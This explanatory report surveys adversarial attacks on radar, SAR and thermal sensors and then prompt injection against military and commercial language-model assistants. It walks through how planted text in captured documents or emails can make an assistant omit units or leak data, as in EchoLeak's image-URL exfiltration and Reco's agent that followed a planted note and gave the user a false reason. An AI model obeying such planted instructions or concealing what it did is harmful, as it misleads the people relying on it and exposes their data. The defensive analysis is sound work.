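An attacker without access to the target model might still succeed. An arrangement computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time. Arrangements computed on the other models were less effective when transferred, and MobileNetV2 resisted all of them better than the other targets did.

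These figures all come from simulation. The calculation leaves out echoes that bounce between a reflector and the hull, and it treats a reflector as visible even where the vehicle would block it. Some of the chosen positions might cover a hatch or a gunsight, and the crew would have to realign the reflectors whenever the vehicle moved. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues write that no one has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a SAR system.

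### False echoes, old and new

*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes how armed forces deceived radars long before machine learning. They jammed radars with noise, released chaff (clouds of reflective strips that clutter the radar picture), and used towed or self-propelled decoys that imitate the aircraft they protect.

Since the 1990s, jammers have also used *digital radio frequency memory*, which records the radar's pulse and replays a nearly perfect copy with a different delay or frequency. The radar then detects a target at a false distance or speed. The copy only has to be strong enough to cross the detection threshold, even if it is weaker than the real echo. If the radar combines many pulses, the copies must also keep a consistent phase from one pulse to the next. Otherwise, their energy spreads across the spectrum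 and the false target fades. In a technique called range-gate pull-off, the jammer delays each copy slightly more than the last, so the tracking software follows the false echo away from the real aircraft.

Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise which type of jamming a radar is receiving, so that the radar can respond. In October 2026 Xing and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, attacked such networks. Their simulated jammer changes its own signal by at most 5% of the maximum amplitude to make the network misidentify the jamming. They computed the changes on one network, with random delays, phase shifts and noise, then tested them on others. Across nine networks and ten types of jamming, the average black-box success rate was 67%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. The rate fell to 43% when they transferred changes from recurrent networks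 to transformers, which process signals very differently.

The changes preserved the original deception. When Xing and colleagues passed one altered signal, a set of false targets, through a matched filter, its highest peak lost no power, but the noise floor rose by 5.8 decibels, or nearly fourfold. They consider this increase small enough for a radar's false-alarm control to tolerate, but they report no test with such a control. The networks read the signal before matched filtering, so the attack did not have to fool a model that sees only the filtered output.

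The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Military radar data is classified, so Xing and colleagues generated all the signals themselves, and the substitute and target networks worked on the same kind of data. Computing each altered signal took 0.8 seconds, but a jammer has only microseconds to reply. The team has not yet transmitted any of these signals over the air.

Both attacks use familiar equipment, corner reflectors in one and a repeater jammer in the other, but they are new in optimising the signal against a learned model, usually to make the model mislabel something the radar has detected correctly. The attacker needs a copy of the model or a good substitute, whereas a decoy or a replayed pulse can work against a radar with no learned software. Neither study compares its attack with a classical one of similar cost. However, an opponent that already carries a programmable jammer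 might need little extra hardware to make the optimised changes, so they are more likely to supplement classical deception than to replace it.

### Does learning make radar imaging more fragile?

Neither study tested conventional software on the same task, so neither shows whether a learned model is easier to fool than the software it replaces. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the short-range imaging that airport body scanners use, in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*. Their attacker transmits into the scanner's receiver so that the software reconstructs a false picture. They recorded real echoes and attack signals with two small commercial radars, then simulated attacks on five classical and five learned reconstruction algorithms.

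To erase an object from the picture, the attacker needed on average 0.23 times the scanner's power against the classical algorithms and 4.6 times against the learned ones. Replacing it with a different object took 0.38 and 1.5 times the scanner's power, respectively. One learned algorithm raises the average for erasing because the attacker needed 12.5 times the scanner's power against it. Erasing an object still took 1.6 times the scanner's power against the weakest learned algorithm, more than three times as much as against the strongest classical one. When Dorje and colleagues limited the attacker to a tenth of the scanner's power, erasing still clearly worked on three of the five classical algorithms. At that limit, the learned algorithms produced pictures closer to the real object than to the blank image the attacker wanted.

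A likely reason is that the simplest classical algorithms are linear, so the picture is the sum of the object's contribution and the attacker's. The attacker can therefore cancel the object by transmitting the opposite of its echo. A learned algorithm combines the two contributions less predictably.

The algorithms were not all compared on the same data, because three of the learned ones could process only simulated data. The attacker also knew the scanner's position, timing and waveform, and could synchronise with it more precisely than today's low-cost hardware allows. Still, learning made image reconstruction harder to attack in this experiment. A recognition model that classifies the reconstructed image, such as AConvNet, could be attacked separately, but the experiment did not include one.

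### Patterns of heat

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that printed colours do not fool an infrared camera, because it records emitted heat rather than reflected light. The attacker has to change a surface's temperature or its *emissivity*, which is the heat it radiates as a share of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature. Aluminium foil has a low emissivity, so it can look cold to the camera even when it is as warm as the cloth around it.

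Physical attacks have worked better in tests against infrared sensors than against overhead cameras, though at much shorter range. For *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues fixed squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside ordinary-looking clothing. The YOLOv9 detector missed the wearer 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors. When the squares were placed at random, those rates fell to 27% and 23%, so most of the effect came from their arrangement.

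A fixed pattern may stop working when the background changes. For *AdvDyn* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues, also at the National University of Defense Technology, built a patch of 24 elements whose emissivity changes with voltage. With the pattern suited to each setting, it hid people from YOLOv5 82% of the time against vegetation and 56% of the time in a city. A general-purpose foil patch scored 82% and 53% in the same settings, so the electronics added little in this test. The abstract reports up to 91.55% for switching patterns, but the nearest result in the paper's tables, 91.18%, comes from fixed foil patches designed for vegetation.

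Chen and colleagues filmed mostly at 2 to 8 metres, with some tests beyond 15. Thermal cameras have coarse resolution, so fine patterns blur as the range grows. Both teams tested people, so their results may not apply to a launcher with a hot engine.

### Missile-warning radars and satellites

There appears to be no public test of an adversarial attack on a missile-warning radar or on the infrared satellites that watch for launches. This is weak evidence about how vulnerable these sensors are, because any such test would probably be classified.

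The US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era Defense Support Program and is preparing to field a new missile-warning architecture, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) shows that learned detection is technically possible in orbit. It describes a civilian project whose models, each smaller than a megabyte, find fires in infrared images on board a satellite. Researchers also train models to find small, distant infrared targets, a task closer to missile warning. Some of these models are "adversarial networks", according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), but the term refers to a training method in which two networks compete, not to an attack.

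The tests on people are a poor guide to launch detection. A warning satellite sees a rocket's exhaust as a bright spot a few pixels wide at most, too small to show a pattern like the one inside the clothing. Chen and colleagues' patch changed the apparent temperature by 2 to 3 °C, far too little to disguise a rocket exhaust. To fake a launch, an opponent would need a heat source that brightens and moves like a rocket.

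An attacker probably has a better chance against radar when it is used to tell warheads from decoys. The Pentagon's September request for AI tools, reported by Peck, concerned this kind of confusion. An opponent designs its own decoys, so it could in principle optimise their shape against a learned model, much as Lemeire and colleagues optimised their reflectors. It would need a good substitute for the classified model, and it would rarely find out whether a design had worked. Where commanders cross-check independent sensors, the decoy would have to fool those as well.

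## How prompt injection takes over a language-model assistant

A prompt injection is usually a few sentences of ordinary language. An attacker can type one into a document and leave the document where the other side will find it, and armed forces deliberately collect their opponents' documents. Fooling a radar or an image model, by contrast, requires an attacker to compute a signal and then reproduce it in the physical world.

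### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. At each step it computes

*P*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

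When an analyst asks for a summary, the assistant's software builds the sequence *t*₁ to *t*ₙ by joining the operator's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the documents. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but the model receives them as input like everything else. The formula has no separate place for commands. Any token in the sequence can raise or lower the probability of any word in the answer. This is necessary because a summary that the documents could not influence would be useless.

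Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a document. This training usually makes a model much more likely to follow the operator, but it does not create a rule that the software checks before it acts, so some wordings of an injected instruction still work. Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because an analyst may upload a report template and want the model to follow its directions.

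The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, just after Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted to the model GPT-3 for translation could make it write something else instead. In that demonstration, the attacker typed the text in directly. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, which doesn't require the attacker to have access to the assistant. They showed that instructions planted in a web page could take over Microsoft's Bing chatbot when a user had the page open.

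### The confusable deputy

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and perhaps read or delete the whole table. The standard fix is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text. The database works out what the command does before it fills the gap, so the text cannot alter the command.

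In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two leads experienced developers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so a protection can enforce the separation, but a language model only ever predicts the next token. Developers can mark which passages are data, or train the model to give them less weight, but the underlying technology does not distinguish data from instructions. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

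David C suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy* instead. The deputy is a program with permissions that the person making a request lacks. In Norm Hardy's classic 1988 example, a compiler had permission to write to a computer centre's billing file, and a user could make it overwrite the bills by naming that file as the place for its output. Programmers can fix such a flaw by having the compiler use only the user's permissions when it opens a file the user has named. This works because the compiler can identify whose request it is handling, which a language model cannot do reliably. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable".

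He concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the application may not be a good use for a language model. By that standard, it would be hard to justify letting a model summarise missile alerts for officials who never see the original alerts.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention "impossible in the general case". A reader objected in the comments that the paper Schneier relied on is about jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. The reader accepted that present models, which run everything through one stream, may always be confusable to some degree, but thought other designs were possible. The objection is fair, since David C describes how current models work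 and offers no proof about all future ones. But a separate channel for commands would stop only planted commands. The documents would still have to influence the summary, so a captured report containing a plain lie could still mislead the model.

### A captured document in an intelligence cell

A hypothetical intelligence cell tracks an opposing division near a border. Every morning an assistant reads forty new items, including captured documents, web reports and the cell's own patrol reports, and drafts a one-page summary of which units have moved. One item is the supply report from the abandoned laptop described earlier, which contains an instruction in pale text to leave out a brigade, in this case the 4th.

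The opponent wrote that line without knowing which model would read it, what the operator's instructions would be, or whether anyone would pick up the laptop. It could improve its chances by testing different wordings on public models and leaving several versions in different places.

When an analyst uploads the report, the software extracts the text. Extraction usually discards colour and type size, so the model receives the pale line, which the analyst doesn't see, in the same form as the lines about diesel and spare parts. (If the software passes the page to the model as an image instead, very pale type may be invisible to the model too.) The software then joins all forty items to the operator's instructions.

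Without the planted line, the model would very probably include the 4th Brigade in its list of units that moved overnight, because two patrol reports mention it. The line lowers that probability. With a current model, the drop will usually be too small to matter, and the model may point out the odd instruction to the analyst. If the drop is large enough, the summary omits the brigade but otherwise reads normally.

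How much the opponent gains from this depends on what else the assistant can do. If it can only write text, the opponent has distorted one page for one set of readers, receives no information in return, and does not find out whether the planted line worked. The damage is limited if the commander also gets satellite detections of the brigade. It can last longer than a day if the cell saves its summaries where the assistant looks up background, because the next summary then starts from an incomplete picture. A subtler instruction might have the assistant mention the brigade but describe its movement as a routine exercise. Scharre warns in a commentary for CNAS that, even without an attacker, a model might feed analysts information that confirms what they already believe. Analysts would be unlikely to question a summary that a planted instruction had slanted in the same direction.

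If the assistant can also search the cell's internal files with the analyst's permissions, the opponent can describe what it wants without knowing any file names. It might use the planted line to request background on informants near the border. The informants' names would then appear in a summary that goes to far more people than the original files did, although nothing would yet have left the network. The opponent could also make a false assessment more convincing by having the assistant cite genuine files that happen to support it.

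The security company Reco demonstrated this step in a civilian setting. It planted a fake internal note in a sales record that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable model then read. The agent had been instructed to treat such records as data and never to follow directions inside them, but it still looked up an unrelated company's deals and told the user it was checking for a possible overlap. This single case, reported by a company that sells security products, shows that this can happen but not how often.

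If an assistant can send messages and task other systems, an opponent can act through it. It could email the informants' names to an outside address. It could also tell a neighbouring unit, in the analyst's name, that the 4th Brigade is still in its garrison, and the unit would have little reason to doubt a colleague. If another AI agent reads that message, the opponent's text enters a second model's input. If the assistant can task a drone, it could send the drone away from the river crossing that the brigade is about to use.

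David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant can use. This is sensible for design, but it somewhat overstates what the opponent can do here. The opponent cannot see the screen or correct a mistake, and must fit the whole plan into a line it wrote days earlier.

### Gray Swan's results

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents with planted text. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers to build a benchmark from the results, removing duplicates and keeping attacks that had worked across several models. Gray Swan runs these attacks on new models in scenarios that involve writing code, using tools or operating a graphical interface. An attack succeeds if the model takes a harmful and irreversible step, such as leaking private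 data, destroying files, compromising a system or making a payment.

In July 2026 Schneier quoted Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 5. Single prompt injection attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% within 15 attempts.

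| Model | Attacks used | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Smaller set, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller set, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | 0.4% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |

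The 2.0% and 8.5% figures come from different test sets, so they don't show that OpenAI's model is four times as easy to hijack. After July, Anthropic's report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts more than doubled, to 4.8%. Anthropic also now requires outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, which pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this made little difference to the results for its Fable models, so the added attacks and scenarios are more likely to have caused the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored worse on OpenAI's later set than in July.

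The two later sets are nearly the same size and both draw on competitions from the first half of 2026, so they probably overlap a good deal. However, Gray Swan tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on and the Claude models without Anthropic's specific protections against injection. Models also tend to do worse on the benchmark if they were targets in the competitions, because competitors tailor their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves out models that were targets in recent competitions. The closest available comparison, 4.8% for Opus 5 against 8.5% for Astra, is still rough.

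Fable 5.1's figure is based on only 5 successes in 7,124 runs, the sum of Anthropic's counts. If the runs were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16% would fit that count. Most of the successes came when the model operated a graphical interface, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used tools. The intelligence cell's assistant, which calls search and messaging functions, most resembles the tool-use scenarios. An agent that clicked through a map display as an analyst does would be closer to the graphical-interface scenarios.

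Smaller models may be less resistant to prompt injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant on the benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, again mostly in graphical interfaces. An organisation that summarises thousands of captured pages a day has a reason to choose a smaller, cheaper model.

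The benchmark's results apply best to an assistant that can act, and they give little guidance on one that only writes, because none of the harmful steps tested involves leaving a military unit out of a summary. Developers train models to be wary of deleting files or sending money to strangers. Models may be less likely to resist an instruction to omit a unit, because the omission looks far more innocent.

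### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each injection attempt succeeds independently at Opus 5's July rate of 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%. The chance rises to 18% with a hundred attempts and 86% with a thousand, which a state could easily make by publishing a thousand web pages.

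Gray Swan measured 2.0% within 15 attempts, which is lower than the formula's figure, and rounding alone cannot explain the gap. A better explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so attempts are not independent. Suppose that 10% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of fifty and none succeed in the other forty-nine. The average rate is still 0.2% per attempt. But the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, in the weak scenario and zero in the others, which averages out at 1.6%. Even a thousand attempts would raise the average only to 2%. Any such unevenness pulls the measured figure below the formula's, because extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or never will.

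The effect is clearer in older results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's tests of an earlier Claude model with what the firm considered very strong attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

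This is only partly reassuring for the intelligence cell, which runs one assistant with one set of instructions and one set of tools. In the example above, the cell could not tell from a published average of 0.2% whether its assistant never fails or fails one time in ten.

### Attackers who adapt, and other tests

The benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, but a determined opponent would write new ones. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 also gives results for Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve with practice. Shade practised on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of its attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most resistant model on the fixed benchmark, but Shade succeeded in more scenarios against it than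 against Opus 5 (27) or Claude Sonnet 5 (7), with all three models using extended reasoning.

Anthropic also ran the test with *probes*, which inspect incoming material for text that looks like a planted instruction. Shade's successes fell to 18 scenarios against Fable 5.1, 11 against Opus 5 and 5 against Sonnet 5. Anthropic describes the test as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker would not know the exact scenario and would risk discovery with each failed attempt. This reasoning applies strongly to a classified network but less to GenAI.mil, whose models also have public versions.

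Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests than in Gray Swan's, withstanding 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in these tests, so Gray Swan's figure is probably a better indication of how well Astra resists outside attacks.

The ranking of models changes again on longer office tasks. For *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor hid attacks in work such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. At five attempts, the attack success rate was 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against both Opus 5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented Fable 5.2 in November as the successor to Fable 5.1. Each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the ranges overlap and the test does not show that Astra is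 safer. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in reporting high rates, but its scenarios resemble staff work more than most coding tests do.

The same test shows how much a model's exact version can matter. Attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% of the time against Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 2.4%, while the older Gemini 3.6 Flash had 22.4%. Someone who knows only that GenAI.mil offers Grok and Gemini therefore knows very little about how often an injection would work there.

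The way a document reaches the model may also matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test covered, but was more likely to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in. One plausible reason is that pasted text arrives as part of the user's message, which the model is trained to follow. If so, when an analyst pastes a captured letter into the chat, the model might treat the enemy's instructions as the analyst's.

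Still, models have become much harder to hijack in some settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios when the model ran as a browser agent inside Anthropic's own software. That result would not necessarily hold for a military system that used the same model with different software.

### Warnings from officers

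In late 2025 several current and former military officers told Defense News that adversaries were likely to use prompt injection to steal files, distort public opinion or turn chatbots against their users. Liav Caspi, who served in an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, compared a successful injection to "having a spy in your ranks" that could delete records or bias decisions. He now runs a security company, which had recently found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding reassuring, but its security chief, Dane Stuckey, also called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" and said adversaries would spend significant time and resources on it.

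Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard and a former Army cyber officer, was more confident about the Army's own tools. He uses Ask Sage, a platform that lets the Army restrict which Army data a language model can reach. Caspi compared an injected assistant on such a platform to an insider locked in one room. Slonopas worried more about power plants and water utilities that the military depends on. He described an exercise in which an AI attacker defeated human defenders who could watch its traffic. That exercise tested how fast an AI can break into a network, so it is not evidence about planted documents.

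No successful injection against a military system appears to be publicly known. The two cases Defense News describes involved civilian products. In one, a researcher hid commands in a document about horses, and OpenAI's Atlas browser replied "Trust No AI" when asked to analyse it. In the other, a flaw in Copilot might have let attackers steal emails. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage and a former software chief of the US Air Force and Space Force, said his company had stopped many attacks and spoke of China's use of offensive AI, but he did not say that any of those attacks was a prompt injection.

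As with missile-warning sensors, the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened, because of secrecy and because an attacker would have no reason to announce one. If the assistant could only write text, the cell might never learn that an instruction in a supply report had caused it to leave a brigade out of the summary.

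## How an injected assistant leaks sensitive data

A planted instruction can make an assistant leave a brigade out of a summary even if the assistant can only write text. Stealing the names of informants is harder, because the names also have to reach the opponent.

### Three conditions for a leak

An assistant can leak data to an attacker if it can reach private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can send information somewhere the attacker can see it. Willison set out these three conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Data can leave by email, but also in the address of a web page the assistant requests or a link the user clicks. Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions by itself. It let an assistant read public bug reports, which anyone can file, then open private code and post proposed changes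 that exposed what it had found.

The probability that one planted document causes a leak is

*P*(leak) = *P*(read) × *P*(followed | read) × *P*(out | followed)

The probability of a leak is the product of three factors, which are the chance that the assistant reads the attacker's document, the chance that it then follows the instruction in it, and the chance that private data then reaches the attacker. Training a model to resist injection lowers the second factor, but not to zero. A designer can make the first factor zero by keeping untrusted content away from the assistant, or the third zero by denying it either private data or any way to send data out.

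If the intelligence cell's assistant could read web pages and captured papers but no internal files, a planted line could still distort its summary but could not make it leak informants' names. If it read only what the cell's own staff had written, the opponent would have no way to plant a line. That second restriction is difficult to arrange in intelligence work, where staff have to read the opponent's documents and often copy passages from them into their own reports.

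The easiest way to prevent these leaks is usually to block the route by which data leaves. Willison lists fourteen earlier leaks of this kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by blocking that route. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model and found that limits on outgoing traffic worked considerably better than defences in the prompt.

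### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security start-up Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. The company named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with instructions worded as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. The recipient did not have to open the email. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack started when the recipient later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as the rules on leave. Copilot's retrieval software then fetched the email as a relevant document.

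Copilot could access the user's email, stored files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to SC Media. The attack could take anything in the model's input at the time. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, that included the whole chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched.

Copilot could not send emails itself, so the researchers leaked the data through its answer. The planted instructions made Copilot include an image whose web address contained the stolen data. The user's software loads images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data. Microsoft had blocked images from unapproved sites, but the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that the email told Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image. Security researchers call this a "zero-click"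 attack, although the victim still had to ask Copilot a question.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft tried a fix in April and then found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. The official record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

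Microsoft said that no customers were affected and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a successful theft would have looked much like an application loading a picture. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was in real use, but the only known attackers were researchers. The case shows that a well-defended commercial assistant could leak internal files to a stranger, but not how often opponents try to make one do so.

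The security company Varonis later found other leaks in the same product. In June 2026 it disclosed SearchLeak, which could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link, The Next Web reported. Microsoft patched another leak that Varonis had found in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

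These cases apply most directly to military offices that use commercial assistants on unclassified networks, where outsiders can send email and software can load web pages. GenAI.mil can use information from the web, so it may meet all three conditions. Public descriptions do not make clear whether its agents can send data to an address an attacker chooses.

### Leaks inside a separated network

The US military keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret material on separate networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports.

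Separation from the internet would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outsider could not have emailed the user and the image request could not have reached the attacker's server. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* argues that the existing barriers between networks, and the clearances needed to use them, make prompt manipulation less of a concern. The security vendor F5 disagrees, arguing in *IL5/6 won’t save you* that injected text can still make a read-only model leak information inside an accredited network. F5 bases this claim on how models work, not on test results.

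Both can be right, because they concern different leaks. Separation removes the route to the internet, but the assistant's answers still go to other people on the network. The insider that Caspi described to Defense News is confined to that network, though a classified network may have thousands of users.

Most of those people don't need to know most of the secrets there. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company. An analyst who works on Iraq should not be reading reports from agents in China, but an assistant with access to everything could give her the agents' real names if she asked. An injected instruction could make the assistant disclose them without her asking.

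Security engineers have had a formal rule against this since the 1970s, the Bell-La Padula model, whose later development Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, reviews. In the version with compartments, every document and every reader has a level, such as secret, and a set of compartments, such as "informants". Information may flow from *A* to *B* only if

level(*A*) ≤ level(*B*) and compartments(*A*) ⊆ compartments(*B*)

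The rule must also hold when information reaches a reader indirectly, such as through a summary. A summary of several documents must therefore carry the highest classification level among them and all of their compartments. If the cell's assistant reads thirty-nine ordinary secret reports and one informant file, only people cleared for the informant compartment may read the summary.

Applying this strictly would stop the leak but also keep the morning summary from most of the staff who need it. The cell would be tempted to label the page by what it appears to contain. If a planted line had brought in an informant's name, the name could then go out under the wrong label. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) describes a case where the analyst never sees the original document, only a neat answer that is "also a data spill".

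Some systems give each group of users a separate document library, as German describes, so the Iraq analyst's assistant has no China reports to retrieve. This limits what the assistant can show its own user, but it does not help when she is cleared for informant files and the people who receive her summary are not.

A disclosure to the wrong colleague is a security breach, but it helps the opponent only if the opponent has a spy on the network. A spy cleared for the network but not for the informant compartment could leave a document in a shared folder, wait for a better-cleared colleague's assistant to read it, and look for the names in the summary. All three conditions would then hold without any connection to the internet. The spy could also see whether the attempt had worked and try again, which the opponent who abandoned a laptop cannot do. No such case appears to be public.

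Secrets can also leak slowly through reports. Staff turn a top-secret assessment into a secret briefing, and then perhaps into unclassified guidance for troops. According to the manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, a *cross-domain solution* inspects and filters data passing between networks of different classification. A filter can look for markings, keywords and suspicious file types, but a secret that a model has restated in plain words may contain none of them. A human reviewer might recognise the secret, or might miss it because they don't know the fact came from an informant. The opponent would still need access to the less classified network and could not control when, or whether, the information arrived there.

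### Links between allies

According to The Hacker News (2026), coalition partners will also need access to military AI, and careless arrangements could risk "collapsing" separate networks together.

One ally might quote a captured document, including an instruction planted in it, in a report on a shared network. A second ally's assistant could then read the report, search that ally's national files as instructed, and post an answer that draws on them to the shared network. An opponent that had broken into the less well-defended ally's systems could collect the answer there. The assistant would have passed information from the second ally's national files to the shared network even though the two countries had never connected their national files.

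Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, consider allies that build a shared model through *federated learning*. Each country trains a copy on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model's weights, which the alliance combines. Lee and colleagues warn that a hostile or compromised member could query the shared model repeatedly until it revealed, say, the locations of another member's missiles. They call this prompt injection, although the attacker plants no document and is a user trying to extract what the model learned in training. They ran no experiments, so the paper describes how such a leak might happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

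Allies may share less intelligence if they doubt that others can protect it. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have reason to ask how wider AI access affects the material they send to Washington. It gives no example of allied material leaking through an AI system.

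### Harmless items that add up to a secret

*Aggregation* means combining pieces of information that are harmless separately but harmful together. In 2024 Captain Xavier Lugo, then head of the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said that enough small pieces of unclassified information could together show where a unit would be and when. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) also quotes him mentioning maintenance manuals.

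A few clues can go a long way. Suppose an army has *N* battalions, one of which is about to deploy, and each of *k* documents fits that battalion and, by chance, a fraction *f* of the others. If the clues are independent, the expected number of other battalions that fit all of them is

(*N* − 1) × *f*ᵏ

If there are 64 battalions and each document fits a quarter of the wrong ones (*f* = ¼), three documents leave about one wrong candidate on average. These might be a catering order, a notice cancelling leave and a request for winter tyres. Five documents leave an average of 0.06 wrong candidates, so usually only the right battalion remains. Real clues overlap, so an analyst would need more of them.

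This defeats the labelling rule above. If all five documents are unclassified, the rule labels their summary unclassified too, even though it reveals a planned deployment. An injected assistant on an unclassified network could therefore leak a secret without opening a secret file. An opponent that already had the documents could use its own model to combine them and would need no injection.

Analysts worried about aggregation long before language models. A 2024 article from Canisius University points out that older software drew its inferences from a limited set of rules that people had written and could check. Nobody can list everything a language model might infer. Lugo also cautioned that a secret the model appears to reveal may be wrong, which applies to attackers too.

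### Leaks that need no planted instruction

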